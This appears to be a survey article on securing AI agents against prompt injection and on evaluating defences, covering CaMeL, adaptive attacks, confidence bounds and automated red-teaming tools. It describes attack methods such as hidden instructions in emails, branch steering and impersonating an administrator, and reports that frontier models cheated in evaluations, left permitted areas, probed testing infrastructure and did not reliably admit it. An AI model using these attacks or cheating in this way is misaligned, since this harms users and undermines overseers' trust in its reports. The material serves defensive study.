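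Pérez-Acle also uses a variant of Vassilev's search program. The program looks for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program can't certify this one, so the program never acts and is safe. This time the unprovable statement is that the program is safe, which is the one that matters. But the gatekeeper's error is rejecting a safe program, which lets nothing harmful through. The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that every guardrail has a prompt that breaks it.

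A time limit makes the question answerable in principle, but answering it can take a lot of computation. A program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts, so a gatekeeper that is always right must take about as long to check some programs as to run them. Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them deliberately. A test that ran each of 2.2 million random programs for 128 steps caught every one known to be unsafe.

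### Guarantees by design

Pérez-Acle ends by showing that a gatekeeper can meet all its obligations without classifying everything, if there is a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. The bank's five questions are a list of this kind. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) applies similar reasoning to agents. It describes reliable guarantees as unlikely for general-purpose agents built on current language models, and recommends limiting an agent so that untrusted text it has read can't trigger any action with harmful consequences.

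CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a well-known design that does this. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. CaMeL divides the agent's work between two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program to carry out the task. It never sees the emails or web pages involved. The quarantined model reads those but has no access to the privileged tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the operator's security policies before each tool call.

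Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague. The program finds the file, has the quarantined model summarise it, and emails the summary to that colleague. If someone has hidden an instruction in the notes to send them to an outsider as well, the quarantined model may follow it and write something odd in the summary. But that model can't send email, and the program's only email step sends to the colleague. The design resembles the parameterised queries that protect databases, because the commands are fixed before the untrusted text arrives.

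Peters-Gill and colleagues call this guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted text may affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new action. The security policies cover some of the remaining risks, for example by blocking emails that would send private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

The guarantee does not cover jailbreaks, because CaMeL trusts the user, and the user is the attacker Vassilev has in mind. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a security company's response, Tallam and Miller (2025) add that a summary could repeat a malicious instruction to a human reader, who might follow it, and that someone could infer a secret from how long a program runs or how often it repeats a step. The interpreter can also have bugs. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that other researchers found it sometimes keeps labelling a value as trusted when the value depends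 on untrusted data.

CaMeL's main drawback is that it prevents the agent from finishing some tasks. The privileged model has to plan everything before it sees any data, so it can't add a step when a file contains something unexpected. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL cut the share of attacked tasks in which the attack succeeded from 30.7% to zero, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 63.5% to 30.0%.

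CaMeL reduces task success less in newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks shared among several agents. Putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The security benefit also looked smaller for these two. In a separate test of 949 attacked tasks per model without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 1.5% of tasks against Fable 5 and in none against GPT-5.5. However, the attacks came from an existing benchmark, and the researchers warn that adaptive attackers in a large competition succeeded against every frontier model tested.

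Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect in this way, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance, with branches for whatever the screen might show. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's plans on simpler tasks. The resulting agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

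Foerster and colleagues also found an attack, which they call branch steering, that adds no action to the agent's plan. Plans for web tasks usually include a step that closes cookie notices, so an attacker can make an advertisement look like one. The agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's site. A security policy is of little use here, since a click on a pair of screen coordinates could mean anything. The researchers tried having a second model check the first, and comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, but they regard any such defence as probabilistic. For these agents, CaMeL's firm guarantee covers only which actions are in the plan.

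The guarantee can also fail when protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system from three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection but no additional security policies. One coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. A user asked the system to summarize the applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its privileged model therefore read the hidden instruction and planned the extra email. Connecting a second agent is thus one of the changes that call for a new test.

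Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains data from a tool. Across the five models, the average attack success rate over attacked tasks was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered the agents' average success rate on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 percentage points. The guarantee covers agents arranged in a hierarchy, where each one takes requests from a single parent. Extending it to agents that message one another as equals or share a memory is still an open problem.

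## What does a passed security test prove?

An engineer can check CaMeL's guarantee by reading the interpreter's code. For most guardrails, the only evidence of security is a record of failed attacks. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on who designed the attacks and how many attempts they had.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

The cheapest test of an AI system is a static test set, a fixed list of known attacks that testers replay against each new version. Research on image classifiers showed how little passing such a test proves. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting altered images. In 2018 Anish Athalye, working with both of them, showed that some defences stopped standard attacks only by disrupting the calculations those attacks relied on, which left the classifier as weak as before. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues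 argued that a defence must be tested against an attacker who knows how it works and adapts to it.

Researchers who built defences for language models mostly went back to testing them against fixed lists of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

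"The Attacker Moves Second" used four kinds of attack, which all repeat the same loop of proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. Gradient attacks use the model's weights to calculate changes to the prompt. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts. In the fourth kind, people write the attacks, and more than 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

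Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an instruction optimised to prevent jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks beat RPO on 96% to 98% of harmful requests. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. The first two failed in every case tested, and the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate classifiers that screen for attacks.

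The last two defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. The attackers found text that changed the model's task but left the secret word intact. MELON runs the agent a second time with only a request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. With Llama-3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search attack beat MELON in 76% of tasks without using any knowledge of how MELON worked. An attacker who had that knowledge wrote instructions that applied only to the first run, and raised the success rate to 95%.

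Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent jobs such as handling email and booking travel. The table gives the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker achieved their goal. The fixed attack is a template supplied with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack was limited to 800 attempts per task.

| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini-2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
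|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who added any of these defences to that model and ran the static test would have seen a perfect score that had nothing to do with the defence. The adaptive attack usually didn't need its full budget. Against Gemini-2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took between 13 and 46 tries, depending on the defence.

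The headline attack success rate of 90% fits Gemini-2.5 Pro better than GPT-5 Mini, against which the adaptive attack succeeded in 47% to 81% of tasks. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would close the gap, but they didn't test this.

Human contestants did better than the search attack, beating every challenge they were given. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, contestants collectively succeeded in all 29, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. But most single attempts failed. On one challenge, where Prompt Sandwiching protected GPT-5 Mini, about 0.2% of submissions worked. A developer could truthfully say that this defence stopped 99.8% of attacks, even though contestants broke it, so a report has to state whether its success rate counts attempts or attacked tasks.

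The study tested whether each defence could be broken, not what resources an attacker would need. The attackers had generous computing power, and those attacking classifiers also saw the classifiers' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not. The tests followed each defence's original evaluation where possible, so the results don't rank all 12 defences against one another. Nasr and colleagues also left out CaMeL and similar designs, because their design would have made the attack fail in most of the chosen tasks. The researchers think a test can never prove a defence robust, and that the best a tester can do is try hard to break it and fail.

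### Later tests

Several groups have since compared fixed and adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had picked for being vulnerable. Each of six adaptive attacks on the team's own defence, RETA, succeeded less than 10% of the time, but nobody outside the team has as yet designed attacks against it.

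*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) compares a fixed test with an adaptive one, using 300 harmful requests against two small models. The fixed test used one set prompt per request, while the adaptive test used an attacker that could write up to ten. On Qwen2.5-7B, the paper's strongest defence let through 9.7% of requests in the fixed test and 45.0% in the adaptive one. With no defence, the figures were 34.0% and 74.3%. On one of the two models, the fixed test also ranked two defences in the wrong order.

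The attacker's first attempt scored within 7 percentage points of the fixed prompt, so the rise came from the later attempts. Most of the rise on Qwen remained when Bayoumi and colleagues hid the model's replies from the attacker and told it only that each attempt had failed. An attacker therefore doesn't have to be clever to beat a static score, at least on small models like these, because much of the rise comes from trying again.

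Newer models show the same pattern at lower rates. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on their first turn and 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds. Three different attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

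Adaptive testing is also getting easier. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes giving coding assistants such as Claude Code a defence's source code and having them look for its hidden assumptions. The attacks the assistants wrote raised success rates by up to 50–60% against Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defence, DRIFT.

An adaptive attack can still fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which introduces a defence of the same name, tried a published attack program that learns from a reward for successful injections. Against most of the models and defences tested, the reward stayed at zero throughout, so the program had nothing to learn from. *RAISED* states that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

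### What a clean run rules out

Suppose a tester makes n attempts and none succeeds. If every attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If the true rate were above the limit, the chance of a clean run would be less than one in twenty.

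If 1,000 attempted attacks all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who also makes 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or 95%. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show it. To be equally confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has no more than a 1% chance of succeeding, the tester would need about 300,000 attempts without a success.

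*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks from an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The defence that held was an output filter, ordinary code that checks each reply before the user sees it, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on its leak rate is 0.02% per attack. But the rule assumes independent attacks, and these came from one program that kept revising its approach. If that program never tried encoding the secret in a way the filter can't read, its 15,000 failures are very weak evidence that the filter would stop an attacker who does.

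The rule also assumes that the tester reports every run. If the true rate is 0.3%, a test of 1,000 attempts has a 5% chance of a clean result. A team that ran the test 14 times without changing anything would have about an even chance of getting at least one clean result to show its customers. Teams that test continuously have many such chances, so they need to keep records of failed runs too.

Attempts can also be less independent than they appear. If the model and its defences always respond to a prompt in the same way, sending it 1,000 times counts as only one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends that testers report the number of distinct responses as a fraction of the number of attempts.

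Attempts can also cover too few scenarios. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, Opus 4.6 lost only 8.3% of the time overall but 60% of the time in one scenario, where the other two models lost 7% of the time. A test that omitted that scenario would have missed the model's worst weakness. If a tester spreads 1,000 attempts over 20 scenarios and every attempt fails, the sample still contains only 20 scenarios, so by the same calculation up to 14% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable.

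An adaptive attacker most violates the 3/n rule's assumption that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, because each attempt builds on earlier failures. The probability of success rises during the attack, and once the attacker finds a method that works, that probability may stay near 100% for everyone who copies the method. The 3/n rule bounds the success rate only for the kinds of attack the tester used, and a better attacker uses different ones.

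Google DeepMind's tests of its own models show how much a result can depend on the attacker. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, built 100 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make an agent call a tool unrelated to the user's request. Sixteen copies of an attacking model worked on each scenario and shared notes. Gemini 4 Argon resisted each of three older Gemini models in all 100 scenarios within 150 tries. By the 3/n rule, that result would put the upper limit on the attackers' success rate at 3% of scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon was itself the attacker, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% within the full 320.

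The older attackers' results were correct, but they applied only to those attackers. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the safety classifiers and other protections outside the model, so the figures don't describe the finished product. The unwanted tool calls were also mostly harmless in themselves, and a model might resist a plainly malicious request more strongly. Even so, the model came from a family that scored below 1% on attacks taken from a large human contest, and fixed test sets had stopped being very informative about frontier models a year earlier.

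### More attempts and rarer failures

Since a single success may be enough, testers want to know how the chance of one grows with the number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, studied an attack that makes random changes to the characters of a forbidden request and resends it until something works. They measured the share of requests that succeeded within N attempts, here called A, and found that it roughly followed a power law:

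−log A = a·N⁻ᵇ

The constants a and b depend on the model. Suppose 20% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and b is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in attempts then halves the left-hand side, which replaces A with its square root. The share rises to 45% after 1,000 attempts and 67% after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues used such curves to forecast results from a tenth of the samples.

The curve rises slowly because requests differ in how easily they succeed. If every request had a 1% chance of success per attempt, 63% would succeed within 100 attempts and nearly all within 1,000. In practice, some requests succeed almost at once and others hardly ever do, so the curve rises more slowly once the easy ones have succeeded.

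*Escaping Alignment* (2026), a more recent paper, casts doubt on the exact formula because it finds that success doesn't follow a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that the curve speeds up after very many attempts, but the paper attributes this to the limited size of the datasets. Once only the hardest few of a few hundred test requests remain, the rest of the curve depends on them. A forecast over ten times as many attempts may therefore be reasonable, but one over a thousand times as many relies on a curve shape that nobody has established.

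Even in ordinary use, a beta test can miss rare harmful outputs, because it might cover a few thousand prompts while the released model answers billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test prompt by measuring how likely it is to produce the harmful output, instead of recording whether it did so once. For example, a model might refuse two prompts when each is tried once, even though the first has a one in a hundred chance of producing the harmful output and the second has a one in a billion chance. Measuring these probabilities shows the developer that the first prompt would probably produce the harmful output within a few hundred tries.

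Their method works in four steps:

1. Estimate the probability p of the harmful output for each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ increases, so fit a line to these ten points.
4. Extend the line to a share of, say, one in 100,000. The score at that point predicts the riskiest prompt among 100,000.

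If the prompts in use produce harmful outputs with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). In the example with 1,000 tries, every probability is 0.3%.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for deciding whether to worry, but a forecast of 1% could still mean a true risk of 0.1% or 10%. In their tests of the worst single prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Because it depends on only ten prompts, an unlucky sample can distort the forecast. It also assumes that the prompts in use come from the same source as the test prompts and attackers don't adapt. It is therefore much better suited to forecasting accidental failures and unsophisticated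 misuse than attacks by a determined attacker.

### Errors in the scoring

All these calculations assume that the tester can recognise a success. With thousands of replies to read, testers usually leave this to another model, the judge, which can miss successes or report false ones.

False alarms add up over repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks, independently each time. Even a perfect defence will appear to fail on about 10% of tasks after 10 attempts on each, and on about 63% after 100. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with fewer false alarms would make their curve more accurate at high numbers of attempts. Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker stopped as soon as the judge reported a success, so any false alarm counted as a broken defence.

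A clean run is weaker evidence if the judge misses successful attacks. If the judge notices only half of them, the upper limit on the attack success rate after 1,000 apparently clean attempts is 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

An automated attacker can also learn to fool the judge instead of the defence. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had to make a model produce a certain phrase. It earned a high score by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to continue repetitions. Such scores didn't measure the strength of the defence, so the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand to exclude these cases. In the human contest, AgentDojo's automatic scoring also failed sometimes, and human judges had to settle appeals.

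Ordinary code can replace the judge when the attacker's goal is a specific action. Kurakin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the right tool with almost exactly the right values. It is harder to write a rule for whether a chemistry answer would really help someone make a weapon.

A more capable model may interfere with its own scoring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for this in its hacking exercises, where a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat by breaking the rules or leaving the permitted area. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model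 tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

In one exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure, and set off a security alert. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and knows of no successful cheating in its published results. Its cheating rates come from an automated monitor that may miss cases, so they are lower bounds. Asking the models didn't help much, because they didn't consistently admit the attempts and called them wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

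These tests measured hacking ability, but tests of defences have the same problem. An attacking model that steals the answer from the testing software appears to have found a weakness that may not exist. A model asked to repair a flaw can cheat by writing code that handles only the tester's examples, so the program passes while still flawed.

### How long to keep testing

A model that fails to break into a system may only have run out of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports results at different limits on the number of tokens a model may use per task. About 8% of the tasks in one set of hacking exercises were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. No model completed a longer exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. If the success rate is still rising when the test ends,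 the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

Newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones did, so a limit that was adequate last year may now be too low to reveal what a model can do. The same applies to AI attackers used to test defences. In Kurakin and colleagues' strongest test, the share of scenarios broken rose from 13% at 150 tries to 34% at 320, with no sign that it would have stopped there.

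Larger budgets make testing more expensive, which gives testers a reason to stop once more data would add little. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, by Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, recommends replacing fixed-size benchmarks with sequential tests, which check results as they arrive and end when they meet a criterion set in advance. AISI has released a free tool for this, optstop. According to Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, the tool ends a test when the range of plausible success rates is narrower than a chosen width or has stopped shrinking appreciably. In nine trial settings, most with 2,000 planned runs, it would have cut the number of runs by 57% to 97% and given almost the same scores.

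Those settings were mostly unlike a security test, where successes may be extremely rare. The lowest success rate among the pass-or-fail benchmarks was about 5%. When the rate is below 1%, optstop has a safeguard that treats the range as five times its actual width, so testing continues for longer. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, though Pilditch tested it separately.

A rough calculation with the 3/n rule suggests that the safeguard may not be enough for security. The trial settings used a range 5 percentage points wide, which about 60 clean attempts would achieve. The safeguard requires a range of 1 point, which takes about 300. If each try had a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 300 tries would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers who use such a tool for security should therefore choose the width according to how many tries an attacker can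 make.

Pilditch also requires the results to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. That is reasonable for a shuffled list of fixed attacks, but order matters a great deal with an adaptive attacker, whose 300th attempt may use everything learned from the previous 299. The attacker may fail many times while working out how to succeed, so a rule that stops the test when the results stabilize could end it just before the attacker succeeds.

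## How do automated attackers search for new weaknesses?

An automated attacker repeatedly proposes an attack, runs it against the target, scores the result and updates its approach. Designs differ in what they update. Some programs keep a record of earlier attempts in the attacking model's input so that the next attempt can build on them. Others keep statistics on which kinds of test have found failures and use them to choose the next test. Reinforcement learning takes the most compute. It changes the attacking model's weights after successes and failures, so the model can apply what it learned on one target to a new one.

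Even a simple record of earlier attempts and their results helps an automated attacker. In the OpenAI paper *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave a fixed attacking model the same number of queries under two conditions. The model wrote independent attempts in one condition, and in the other it saw the result of each attempt and revised. Revising broke the target in a larger share of test cases, and the gap grew with the number of queries.

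### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. Its agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf, which exposes it to prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained with reinforcement learning to attack this agent. A single attack develops as follows:

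1. The attacker has a harmful goal, such as making the agent send an email or a bank transfer.
2. While still reasoning, it drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator.
3. The simulator runs the Atlas agent as if it had come across the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, then runs the simulator again. It repeats this several times.
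5. It commits to a final attack, and the outcome feeds back into its training.

The record in step 3 is much more useful than a pass or fail. It can show whether the agent overlooked the instruction, considered and rejected it, or began to obey and then stopped, and each case calls for a different revision. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker has information that a criminal lacks. The company hopes that this advantage and its computing power will let it find attacks before criminals do.

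OpenAI chose reinforcement learning for its automated attacker partly because the attacker's goals take many steps and it learns only at the end whether it has succeeded. Most earlier automated attackers had caused simple failures, such as the output of a forbidden phrase or one unwanted tool call. OpenAI's attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps.

In OpenAI's published example, the attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as authoritative, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

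OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks, prioritizing those that still worked, and had released it to all Atlas users by 22 December 2025. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how many attacks the program found, what share of attempts succeeded before and after the retraining, or whether the new version became worse at legitimate tasks. The account is good evidence that the loop can find a serious flaw and lead to a repair, but readers can't judge from it how much safer Atlas became.

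### Later attackers at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published many more figures in July 2026, when it introduced a stronger attacker called GPT-Red. The company started from GPT-5.5, which was its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as it had for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. Wallace and colleagues describe this as the largest documented training run devoted to safety.

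GPT-Red trains by self-play, improving together with the models it attacks. In each round, the training program picks a task, a defending model, a harmful goal, and a place where a stranger's text could enter, such as a search result. GPT-Red may change only that text or a few unprivileged files. It tries out attacks on the defender and submits one. An attack that breaks the rules earns nothing. Otherwise, GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and also finishes the user's task. Requiring the defender to finish the task keeps it from earning rewards by refusing to do anything.

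An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore used many defenders with different strengths. In an early run with nine defenders, attacks that beat one model didn't always beat the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to search for each model's weaknesses.

The methods also became more elaborate. Early in training, the attacker told the defender to ignore its instructions. Later it wrote text that resembled the defender's private reasoning, and the defender continued from that text as if it were its own. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the post that accompanied the paper, the success rate of such attacks reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1 but was below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

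OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public contest in late 2025, none of which it had trained on. Against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. Some of this gap is probably because GPT-Red could try its attacks on the defender and revise them, while the human figure comes from attacks written for the original contest. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without trying it out, and much better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still, so its training helped too.

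In another test, GPT-Red attacked Andon Labs's AI agent, which ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

The results for GPT-5.6 depend heavily on which attacks OpenAI counted. The model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, where the attacker writes as the user and tries to override the developer's instructions. When GPT-Red attacked it in the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded, even without the protections added to a finished product. But Wallace and colleagues also tested the model on sets of attacks they had kept out of training, including the most successful ones and all those on coding agents. These attacks were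 unusually hard to resist, and between 11% and just under 50% of them succeeded, depending on the set. None of these figures measures how much the December update improved Atlas.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind has also attacked its Gemini models continuously. Wallace and colleagues place that work among earlier efforts that either prompted an existing model to attack or trained one on narrow goals in a few environments. Christopher Choquette-Choo and Milad Nasr co-wrote both papers.

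In Google DeepMind's more recent tests, Kurakin and colleagues used a swarm of attackers that needs no special training, so each new Gemini model can become an attacker as soon as it is ready. The companies' success rates don't show which company has the better attacker or the safer model, because their tests used different scenarios, defenders and numbers of attempts.

### New goals and fixed budgets

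A trained attacker is more useful if it can pursue goals that were not in its training. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, tested this at the chip company NVIDIA with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They described each goal in plain language, for example getting the target to write malware. A larger model then produced specific cases, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for judging the target's reply. During training, the attacker received 1 point for a successful attack, 0 for a properly formatted attack that failed, and −0.2 for output that contained no usable attack.

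The attacker succeeded in 85% of attempts on goals from its training, compared with 33.9% for the same model before training. On new goals, it succeeded in 29.4% of attempts, compared with 20.9% before training. A version trained against a different target reached 37.8% on the new goals. Training therefore helped with new goals, but much less than with familiar ones. The drop from 85% to 29.4% may exaggerate the difference, because a model judged success on the familiar goals and fixed programs judged it on the new ones. On some new goals, every attack failed because the preparation step had altered the goal, so the attacker was pursuing a different goal from the one the program checked.

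Automated attackers also have to divide a limited number of tests among many possible weaknesses. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research, describes a way to do this without training any model. A model called the Challenger writes a test, the target responds, and a Judge scores the response. The program first tries each of 12 risk categories once. After that, it often returns to categories where it has found failures, but it still tests the others sometimes.

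For this it uses a method called Thompson sampling. If a category has had n tests and f failures, the program draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

and tests the category with the highest draw. Suppose that one category has failed 3 of 10 tests and another has passed its only test. The average draw is one third for both. But the draws for the second category vary much more, because one test says little, so that category will still often win. If it keeps passing, its draws will shrink and the program will spend its tests elsewhere. In one run of 99 rounds, the first 12 found nothing, the 13th found a failure, and 58 of the remaining rounds went to the two weakest categories.

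Zhang and colleagues compared the adaptive program with replaying stored prompts unchanged, allowing 1,000 rounds for text models and 3,200 for agents. The adaptive program produced a higher failure rate in every target that had results for both methods. The difference was largest for agents, where replay found almost no failures.

A higher failure rate is partly built into the method, which returns to whatever has already failed. The rate doesn't measure how many different weaknesses the program found or how often users would meet them. Many of the failures had little to do with security. On one set of cases, most of the program's tests checked whether a model would repeat and build on false claims or express too much certainty, and prompt injection seldom worked.

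The choice of Challenger strongly affected the failure rate. Zhang and colleagues tested Kimi K2.6 with all 49 combinations of seven Challengers and seven Judges. Failure rates ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, compared with 0% to 5.5% for replay. They averaged 57.8% with GPT-5.5 as Challenger and 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The Challenger explained 73.9% of the variation and the Judge 5.6%, but the Judge could still matter a lot in a particular pairing. With GPT-5.5 as Challenger, the failure rate was 27.7% when Claude Opus 4.8 was the Judge and 77.0% when Gemini was. The researchers ran each combination only once and reported no confidence intervals, so small differences may be due to chance. A company that reports a failure rate should at least say which models wrote and judged the tests.

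### Tools and release checks

Few companies can train their own attacker, but several open-source tools automate parts of the search. NVIDIA's garak is a scanner with probes that send prompts meant to cause a particular kind of misbehaviour and detectors that check the replies for it. Microsoft's PyRIT lets testers assemble their own attacks. They can combine attack strategies, some of which run over several turns of conversation, with converters that translate or encode a request and a scorer that judges the result. PyRIT also handles images, audio and video. With Promptfoo, the tester lists the test cases and models in a configuration file, and the tool runs and grades them. Because the file is easy to rerun, Promptfoo probably suits routine checks better than an investigation of one unusual product.

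Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, argue that testers still spend weeks assembling attacks from such tools. Their company, Dreadnode, has built an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language and chooses from more than 45 attack methods. In a trial on Meta's Llama Scout, without anyone writing code, the agent pursued 68 harmful goals through 674 attacks and 7,727 tries in about three hours.

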